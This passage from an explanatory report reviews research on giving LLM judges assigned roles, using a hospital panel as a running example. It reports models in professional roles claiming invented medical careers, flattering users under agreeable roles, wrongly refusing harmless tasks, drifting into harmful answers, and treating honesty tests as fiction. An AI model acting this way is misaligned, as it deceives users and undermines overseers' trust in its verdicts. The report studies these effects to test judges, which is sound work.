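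| Past choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

These figures are averages over four models that are now old. With eight examples and reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% and 55.8%, which is 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than without examples. This was one of 64 combinations tried on the same test items, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

Examples from anyone might help a model by showing it the task. He and colleagues therefore replaced each annotator's examples with other people's and kept everything else the same. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. The model had picked up something about the individual. None of the demographic studies established this as directly. A role panel could use the same control by scoring each role against the wrong person as well as the right one.

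The effect is small, though. On average, the method did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts whichever of the three options the annotator chooses most often. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, it was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A judge that leaned towards the majority view would do worse than random on those items, so 36% is weak evidence that the method captures an individual's views.

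People who often disagreed with the others were harder to imitate. On helpfulness, people who often chose neutral were also harder to imitate. This is a problem for anyone building a panel, because an unusual judge adds the most to it. It is also unclear how much the method could improve, because He and colleagues did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs again later, and nobody can predict a person's verdicts more reliably than that person's consistency allows.

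If the hospital wants a judge that marks like its own chief pharmacist, eight answers marked by the pharmacist, with reasons, are a better start than a description of the pharmacist. Collecting the reasons took about five times as long per item as collecting the choices. The hospital should compare the result with two simple alternatives: always predicting the pharmacist's most common mark, and giving the model another pharmacist's examples.

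### Named judges and experts

Famous people seem like the easiest for a model to stand in for, because its training data contains so much by and about them. But very few tests, if any, seem to compare the verdicts of a model playing a named judge or expert with that person's actual decisions.

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether a role can stand in for a particular person when they simulated Supreme Court justices. In their basic prompt, they ask the model for remarks consistent with the justice's "style of statutory interpretation and known politics", but not for a vote. A convincing question in a justice's style is weak evidence that the model would decide the case as that justice would.

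*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) prompted 32 models to act as an unnamed judge and asked how they would rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases. The models' positions were closer together than those of the fifteen real justices, so a panel of different models prompted this way would have a narrower range than the court. Nobody seems to have established whether adding the justices' names would widen that range correctly.

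Older statistical models provide a baseline for named roles. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) predicted 70.9% of individual votes over sixty years, using only information available before each decision. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) trained a separate model for each justice on the questions that justice had asked in court, and predicted 73% of votes. Always predicting that the side bringing the appeal wins is right about 60% of the time.

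A fair test of a named role would use cases decided after the model's training data ends, because the model may have seen the results of earlier ones. It would report divided cases separately, since in a unanimous case the same vote is correct for every justice. It would also run each case with the wrong justice's name. If prompting with "Justice Kagan" predicts Justice Thomas's votes as well as prompting with "Justice Thomas" does, the model is predicting the court's votes in general rather than his. Until someone runs such a test on the person in question, a named role's verdict is only a guess about that person's view, and the hospital should present it as a guess.

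### Correcting role ratings with a human sample

A role whose errors are consistent can still be useful if some real people have rated the same material. But the people who agree to give ratings often differ from the people the hospital wants to know about. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) combines these two imperfect sources, the role's ratings and the human ones.

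Suppose 80% of the website's visitors are over 60, but only 20 of the 100 volunteers who rate the chatbot are. The older volunteers give it 5 out of 10 on average, and the younger ones give it 8. The volunteers' overall average is 7.4, but the average among visitors should be $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 8 = 5.6$. The hospital also has an AI judge play visitors of both ages. A statistical model that uses those role ratings predicts 7 for older people and 8 for younger ones, which gives an average of 7.2 for visitors, so both estimates are much too high.

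The method starts with the 7.2 and corrects it using the volunteers:

1. For each volunteer, it subtracts the prediction from the real rating. The average difference is −2 for the older volunteers and 0 for the younger ones.
2. It weights each volunteer by how common such people are among visitors compared with volunteers. An older volunteer gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and a younger one gets $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.
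3. It averages the weighted differences: $(20 \times 4 \times (-2) + 80 \times 0.25 \times 0)/100 = -1.6$.
4. It adds this to the prediction: $7.2 - 1.6 = 5.6$.

In general, with $N_t$ cases from the target population and $N_s$ from the sample, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i}\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j}\hat{\alpha}_j\,(Y_j-\hat{\mu}_j)$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted rating, $Y$ the real one and $\hat{\alpha}$ the weight. The weights can also allow for people who start rating and give up, who count as zero while similar people who finished count for more.

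Reweighting the volunteers' ratings would also have given 5.6 here, without any role. But when the weights are combined with the role's predictions, only one of them has to be right. In the example, the predictions were wrong and the correct weights made up for it. If the predictions are correct, the differences average zero within each age group, so the weights don't matter. Statisticians therefore call the method doubly robust. In practice both are somewhat wrong, and the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small if either is small.

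Guerdan and colleagues tested the method partly on 300 conversations that people had rated for safety from 1 to 4. They made the sample differ from the target population and checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average. The intervals from role ratings alone and from uncorrected human ratings never did. Estimates from role ratings alone were off by 0.34 points on average. The doubly robust estimates were off by only 0.02 points, though their intervals contained the true average 86% of the time rather than the intended 95%.

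The role ratings in that comparison were human ratings with errors deliberately added. Guerdan and colleagues also used role ratings from language models. GPT-5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43, and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23. The better role ratings gave more reliable intervals, but even imperfect ones were usable.

The correction works only if people with the same recorded characteristics rate alike in both populations. If the older volunteers are unusually comfortable with computers, their ratings will still be used to represent all older visitors. If no older people volunteer, weighting can't make up for their absence. The method also corrects only summaries, such as the average or spread of ratings, not individual verdicts. The hospital can use it to find out how visitors rate the chatbot overall, but it can't make the anxious relative's opinion of answer F more trustworthy.

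### Learning how to combine prompts for a group

A program can also learn from human ratings which prompt to rely on for each group. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) predicted whether people from eight groups, such as Asian men or Black women, would find a social media post offensive. It ran each model with four prompts. The first had no demographic role, and the second asked the model to imagine being a member of the group. The third described the group's values, which another model had inferred from fourteen of the group's ratings. The fourth was a role prompt that a model had repeatedly rewritten to improve its accuracy on rated examples.

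A small classifier then learned to combine the four yes-or-no verdicts into one. Four verdicts can form only sixteen patterns, so the classifier amounts to a short table of which patterns mean "offensive" for a given group and model. Eight models and eight groups gave 64 pairs, and Atil and colleagues counted the pairs in which one method was significantly better than another.

| Comparison | Better | Worse |
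|---|---|---|
| Simple role against no role | 34 | 7 |
| Described values against no role | 42 | 8 |
| Rewritten role against no role | 43 | 5 |
| Learned combination against no role | 58 | 0 |
| Learned combination against simple role | 51 | 1 |
| Learned combination against the best majority vote | 29 | 2 |

These results are more favorable to role prompts than those of Occhipinti and colleagues, but they measure something easier, a yes-or-no answer rather than a spread of ratings. The benefit was also uneven. For Hispanic women, the simple role helped one model and hurt two, and the description of values hurt six of the eight models. A severity shift in the wrong direction would explain this, since role prompts made the models call fewer posts offensive, while Hispanic women had called 65% of their posts offensive, more than any other group.

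The learned combination can correct such a shift because it is trained on human labels, which show how often each group says yes. Some of its advantage may therefore come from those labels and not from the variety of prompts. Using all four prompts worked better than using the best two or three, so the prompts complemented each other, but four paraphrases of the plain prompt might do so too.

The classifier learned from 20% of each group's ratings, which is several thousand for White women but about 94 for Native men, the smallest group. A hospital with that many ratings from older visitors could train the same classifier on the plain judge's verdicts alone, then add the role prompts and use fresh ratings to check whether they improve it.

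## What assigned roles do to a model's values and conduct

Human ratings can correct a role that scores too high or too low for the group it represents, but they are less useful when a role changes what the judge counts as a fault. Suppose the hospital adds the role of an old-fashioned ward sister with no patience for fuss. In that role, the model might notice the eight grams in D and mention them in its comments, but still give D a 7 because adults should read the packet. Laddha and colleagues tested strict and lenient roles that told the judge how hard to mark. The ward sister's prompt doesn't do that, but it could still change the verdict by making harm to a careless reader count for less.

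### Moral questions in a hundred roles

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of change with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test of 30 questions about right and wrong. The questions cover harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, and each answer is a number from 0 to 5. Fifteen models answered each question ten times in each of 100 roles from Persona Hub, at a temperature of 0.1.

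The benchmark separates how steady a model is within one role from how far it moves between roles:

$$R=\frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}},\qquad S=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\tau_q$$

Robustness, $R$, depends on $\bar{\sigma}$, the standard deviation of one role's repeated answers to one question, averaged over all roles and questions. Susceptibility, $S$, is the average of $\tau_q$, the standard deviation of the roles' average answers to question $q$. If one role always answers 5 and another always answers 3, then $\bar{\sigma}$ is 0 and $\tau_q$ is 1.

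| Model | Robustness | Spread within a role ($\bar{\sigma}$) | Spread between roles ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

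On all fifteen models, changing the role moved the answers more than twice as far as rerunning the same role, so chance doesn't explain the movement. The low temperature contributed to this gap, since on the OpenAI models robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 differ in spread by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes out about 33 times as robust because that ratio divides by a number close to zero. The two models moved about equally far between roles, and across all fifteen models the correlation between robustness and susceptibility was −0.03. A judge that gives the same verdict on every rerun may therefore still change its values when it gets a role.

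Costa and colleagues suggest that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training, because a model's developer explains nearly all of the differences in robustness between models. They suggest that susceptibility comes mainly from the first stage. This is conjecture, since developers also differ in how they carry out the first stage, and the benchmark included no base models.

Averages over all the models show what three of the more extreme roles did:

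| Role | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Traditionalist about Christmas | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Hardcore football supporter | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The first of these prompts describes only a traditionalist who firmly believes that Christmas belongs in December. The models inferred the rest, and authority rose from one of the lesser concerns to the greatest. The statistician's prompt mentions caution about misreading a type of data analysis. With this prompt, scores on all five concerns are 0.9 to 1.2 points lower than with no role, which looks like a severity shift. Susceptibility counts both severity shifts and changes in the order of concerns, so it overstates how much roles rearrange a model's moral priorities.

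### Whether models keep their values across roles

A year earlier, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, had reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. Seven models, all now old, answered the same questionnaire and a second one about general values in 200 random demographic profiles. On average about 60% of responses fell on a single option. Lee and colleagues concluded that models have a default orientation that roles do not override, and they called this inertia:

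$$I = 1-\frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the answers over the six options, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. Inertia is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 if all six options are chosen equally often.

A question can score high on both inertia and susceptibility. Suppose half of the roles always answer 4 and the other half always answer 5. The entropy is 1 bit, so inertia is 0.61, well above the average for any concern in the 2024 study. The spread between roles is 0.5, only a little below the figure Costa and colleagues found for fairness. Inertia is high because the answers stay in a narrow range, but susceptibility is also high because the roles differ within that range.

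In both studies, answers also varied more across roles on loyalty, authority and purity than on harm and fairness. In the 2024 results, about 90% of the answers on harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring options, compared with 62% to 68% for the other three values. Averaging the 2025 figures over the fifteen models gives a spread between roles of 0.63 for harm and 0.55 for fairness, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for the other three. Some of this difference could be a ceiling effect, because models without a role already rate harm and fairness above 4 out of 5, which leaves little room for a role to raise them.

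The choice of roles probably explains some of the remaining difference, because many of the Persona Hub roles state an attitude and demographic profiles do not. Some demographic details also had far more effect than others. In the second questionnaire, the average score for valuing tradition went from 2.48 for people with no religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, while a person's sex made almost no difference to any value.

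Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three separate sets of 200 profiles, and the results correlated at over 0.99. This is weaker evidence for inertia than it looks, because the averages of large random samples will agree even if the individual roles differ a great deal, just as two large opinion polls can agree about a divided country.

For the hospital, these results suggest that judges given ordinary roles will mostly agree that hurting the patient is bad. They may disagree more about whether an answer should tell the reader to question a doctor's prescription. Neither study used malicious roles or asked a model to judge anyone's work, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict its verdicts.

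### Judging a dispute from inside it

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task closer to judging. The models read 131 accounts of everyday conflicts from Reddit and scored who was to blame, from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the other people). The researchers chose cases that had divided human readers, so the average human score was 3. The 500 roles combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality.

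Ideology and personality moved the scores most, and social class had no significant effect. The author received the most blame under authoritarian-right roles and the least under libertarian-left roles. This pattern resembles what psychologists have found in people, but it could also be a stereotype, like the exaggerated group ratings that demographic profiles can produce. No people with matching profiles judged the same cases.

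Giving GPT-4o a role of any kind made it slightly harder on the author. The average fell from 2.86 without a role to 2.72 over a sample of 100 roles. Reversing the order of the two options had about as large an effect, lowering the average with roles from 2.72 to 2.59. On Llama 4 Maverick, reversing the options raised the average from 2.71 to 3.05.

Putting the judge inside the story had a much larger effect. GPT-4o's average rose to 3.30 when the prompt told it to imagine being the author, and fell to 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent. The figures for Maverick were 3.83 and 2.28. In both cases the model shifted the blame to the other side. The anxious relative on the hospital's panel is also inside the story, since the answers advise someone like that relative. If the hospital wants a detached verdict, a nurse who has watched many anxious relatives might be a better choice.

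Liu and colleagues then had pairs of disagreeing roles argue for up to five rounds. Libertarian roles reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones took longer and agreed less often. When a pair did agree, roles low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to have kept their original answer. A discussion can therefore end on one judge's verdict because the prompt made that judge less likely to change its answer. By the end, the models also gave higher probability to their chosen scores, whether or not they had changed them. Speaking order made no significant difference here, unlike in Ji's panel. Qwen3-235B differed from the other three models in several of these patterns and blamed the other people more often.

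### A preference reading inside the model

A role might change only the words a model produces, or it might also change the internal process that ranks one option above another. In May 2026 Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a process in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They built a probe, a simple formula that reads one quantity from a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text:

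1. The model repeatedly sees two tasks and chooses which one to do. From these choices, a program gives each task a score, $\mu$, which is high if the model usually picks it.
2. As the model reads a task, the program records the activations, $x$, at the end of the message.
3. Using 4,000 tasks, the program finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ for which $\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$ comes closest to the scores.
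4. The researchers test the formula on new tasks. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen.

All of this used the default assistant, with no role. The researchers then took about 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless version on the same topic, added a compliant reply to each, and read the probe at the end of the reply. On Gemma, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones, but 1.15 higher when the prompt assigned an evil character who enjoys other people's suffering.

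The role prompt adds words to the text, so the probe might have reacted only to those words. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on an embedding model, which reads the same text but makes no choices. That probe's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't reverse. However, the reversal on Gemma appeared only when the probe read the end of the reply. The difference moved towards zero without crossing it at the end of the request on Gemma and at both points on Qwen.

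The probe also worked in roles it was not trained on. The evil role's choices correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have failed there. Instead, the probe's predictions from activations in the evil role correlated at +0.24 with that role's choices. The correlation is weak, but the probe beat the same baseline in all six roles, which included a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker.

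Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects the model's choices. They added the direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Across the six roles, the chance of choosing the first task went from about 5% at one extreme of this adjustment to about 95% at the other. They could even make the evil role choose harmless tasks, which its prompt told it to despise. This is hard to explain if the direction represents only obedience to the role prompt.

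Together, these results suggest that several roles on Gemma share part of the mechanism for ranking options, and that a role changes which options rank highly. They don't show that the same character underlies every role. When a probe trained on one role made errors in another, its predictions leaned towards the role it was trained on, with no particular lean towards the assistant. The adjustment that controlled Gemma's choices also failed on Qwen. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, probes barely transferred between that version and the assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05.

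Choosing which task to do is also different from grading an answer. The slacker role tends to choose whatever takes the least effort, which would be a bad trait in a judge that has to check doses, but nobody measured how it grades.

### The assistant as one character among many

A judge with no assigned role may still be playing one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model keeps choosing the character that best fits the context, because it learned to continue texts by many different writers. On this view, later training makes the helpful assistant the default character, and a role prompt is a request for a different one.

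In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles each, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the main ways the averages differed. In all three models, the largest difference ran from fantastical characters, such as a ghost or a bard, to roles resembling the default assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the assistant's end. The main differences were nearly the same in the base version of Gemma 2, so they probably exist before a model learns to be an assistant.

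This is fairly reassuring for a panel of professional roles. A hospital pharmacist role is probably closer to the assistant than a pirate role is, but that closeness suggests the role may not change the judge much. Models in many of the nearby roles still described themselves as AI.

A model can also drift from the assistant persona without a role prompt. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted when a user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest message was a good predictor of how close a model's reply would be to the persona, but a much weaker predictor of the change from its previous reply. The experiment didn't cover judging, but a judge that reads a long conversation with a distressed user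 might drift, while one that reads a single short answer in a fresh run has little opportunity to.

Models in roles further from the assistant gave harmful answers to later questions more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role's content also mattered, since models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel at a similar distance.

### Honesty, flattery and refusal

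Professional roles, the kind most panels use, can make a model misdescribe itself. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open models four questions about the source and limits of their expertise. The models acknowledged in some way that they were AIs in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, but in 36.2% when they had one. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and some answers described a medical school and a surgical residency.

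The prompts invited this, since the neurosurgeon prompt specified 25 years of experience. In a second experiment, adding "Always prioritize honesty" to that prompt raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The general appeal to honesty apparently left it unclear whether the role included claiming the invented career.

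A judge on the hospital's panel might write, "In my years on the wards I have seen this dose cause liver failure." The dose is dangerous, but the experience is invented and should not add weight to the objection. The prompt could tell the judge to cite only the answer and a named reference, never personal experience. Diep did not test that instruction, so the hospital would have to check the comments for invented experience.

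A model's assigned role can affect how much it flatters the user. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested thirteen small models in 275 roles, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, using 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Nine of the models agreed with the user more often when given more agreeable roles, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B.

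However, those same nine models agreed less on average with a role than without one. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.36 without a role to 0.05 with one, while Gemma 3 1B's rose from 0.37 to 0.59. A judge given a kindly role may therefore flatter more than one given a stern role, but still less than one given no role.

A role that makes a model agree less doesn't necessarily make it more honest, because a contrary role will also reject sound opinions. Shah and colleagues detected agreement partly by matching keywords, which could miss a character who agrees in unusual words. The hospital can test for flattery more directly by giving each judge the same answer twice, once with a note that a senior consultant wrote it and is proud of it. If the score is higher with the note, the judge is giving credit for the consultant's status or pride in the answer.

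Concern about hostile or biased output in a role goes back to early chatbots. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande and colleagues reported that some roles made ChatGPT's writing much more toxic. That result is now dated, and later work on refusals gives a reason not to assume that role effects are still that large. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues measured how often sixteen models in 15 demographic roles wrongly refused harmless tasks, including rating politeness and offensiveness. Some roles increased refusals on some models, but the effect shrank as models became more capable, and the choice of model and task also mattered a good deal. They also varied the wording of the prompts, and concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effects of roles.

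Missing verdicts can still distort a panel, and it is hard to predict which roles will produce them. In the moral questionnaire, one of the two roles with the most missing ratings was a researcher who studies moose. Many of the failures occurred because models began their answers with "As a..." instead of the required number.

### What conduct in a role reveals

Suppose a model judging in the role of a gruff ward sister excuses an overdose. The role may have brought out the model's own tolerance for such harm. The model may instead be writing what a gruff character would say, as a novelist does, or it may be following an instruction to be gruff. Researchers disagree about how to tell these explanations apart, and the evidence differs for facts and for preferences.

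*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that a model given a role prompt mostly performs the role without coming to believe the factual claims that go with it. Two models played historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements measured whether the models represented such claims as true. With a role prompt, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, took on the identity every time, but the probe's scores for the false claims barely moved towards true.

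Training the model on 300 answers in character didn't change much either. On a scale where 0 is the model's typical reading for false statements and 1 is its typical reading for true ones, the reading for the period's false beliefs rose by 0.05. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the trained model defended those beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often took the claim back while still speaking as the character.

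Deeper training had more effect. Training a whole character from a written description of its outlook raised the probe's reading by 0.12, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. A hospital that trains a model to be Dr Lindqvist, instead of prompting it, may therefore change more than the model's manner. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how plausible a statement sounds. Even prompted roles had a small selective effect, favouring false claims the character would have believed over equally false ones it would have rejected.

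The preference probe moved much more under a role prompt. On Gemma, it normally scores true statements above false ones, but telling the model it was a compulsive liar reversed the order. The two findings are compatible if a model still represents a claim as false but ranks it higher because the role favours falsehoods. The experiments used different models and roles, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

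The disclosure results favour the explanation that models follow instructions, since adding one sentence made responses in the neurosurgeon role far more honest. But following instructions can't explain everything, because Gemma's choices could be shifted in ways that went against its role prompt.

There is less support for treating a model's conduct in a role as its own disposition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model playing a deceptive character may not itself have any detectable intention to deceive. Larger and newer models also tended to rate many scenarios in one popular honesty test as implausible, which makes them more likely to treat such a test as fiction.

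A 7 for an overdose is just as dangerous if the model was only acting, because the hospital uses the verdict either way. The explanation matters when someone generalises from one prompt to another. The ward sister's verdict is poor evidence that the plain judge has a hidden tolerance for overdoses, and the plain judge's good record doesn't show that the same model will be safe when prompted as the ward sister.

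### The same clear cases for every role

Before adding a role to the panel, the hospital can test it on answers whose faults are not in dispute. Some should be clearly harmful, such as advice to stop warfarin without telling the clinic. Some should be dishonest, such as an answer that cites an invented trial or includes a false claim that a pharmacist has checked it. The rest should be harmless, including a few that are blunt or dull.

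It helps to write the test items in pairs that differ only in the fault, as Gilg and colleagues did with their requests. The plain judge should reliably recognise every fault in the set. Otherwise, a judge given a role might miss a fault because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as may have happened with the eight grams in D, rather than because the role has changed its values.

Every role and the plain judge then score every answer several times, in separate runs and in random order. They also answer two yes-or-no questions: could following this advice hurt the reader, and does the answer claim anything false? Suppose the average scores on the harmful pairs are:

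| Judge | Harmless version | Harmful version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Okafor | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Ward sister | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Okafor is harsher than the plain judge but separates the two versions equally well, so the hospital can correct for the severity. The ward sister hardly separates them. If the model in that role still answers yes to the question about harm, it has recognised the danger but given it little weight. If it answers no, the role has changed what it recognises or reports as harmful. A test with only harmful answers would miss a different problem, where the model in a role also marks down the harmless versions or refuses to score them.

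A test with twenty pairs can expose a bad role, but it is too small to certify that a role is good. A role that catches all twenty harmful answers could still miss as many as 14% of similar ones, at the 95% confidence level ($1-0.05^{1/20}$). With sixty pairs, this upper limit falls to about 5%. Rerunning the same twenty answers doesn't lower it, because that adds no new items. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or rewrites a role.

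The set should leave out questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether answer B is rude, because a role may be on the panel to disagree about them. If the ward sister role fails on the harmful pairs but still names the danger each time, the hospital can ignore that role's scores and keep reading its comments.
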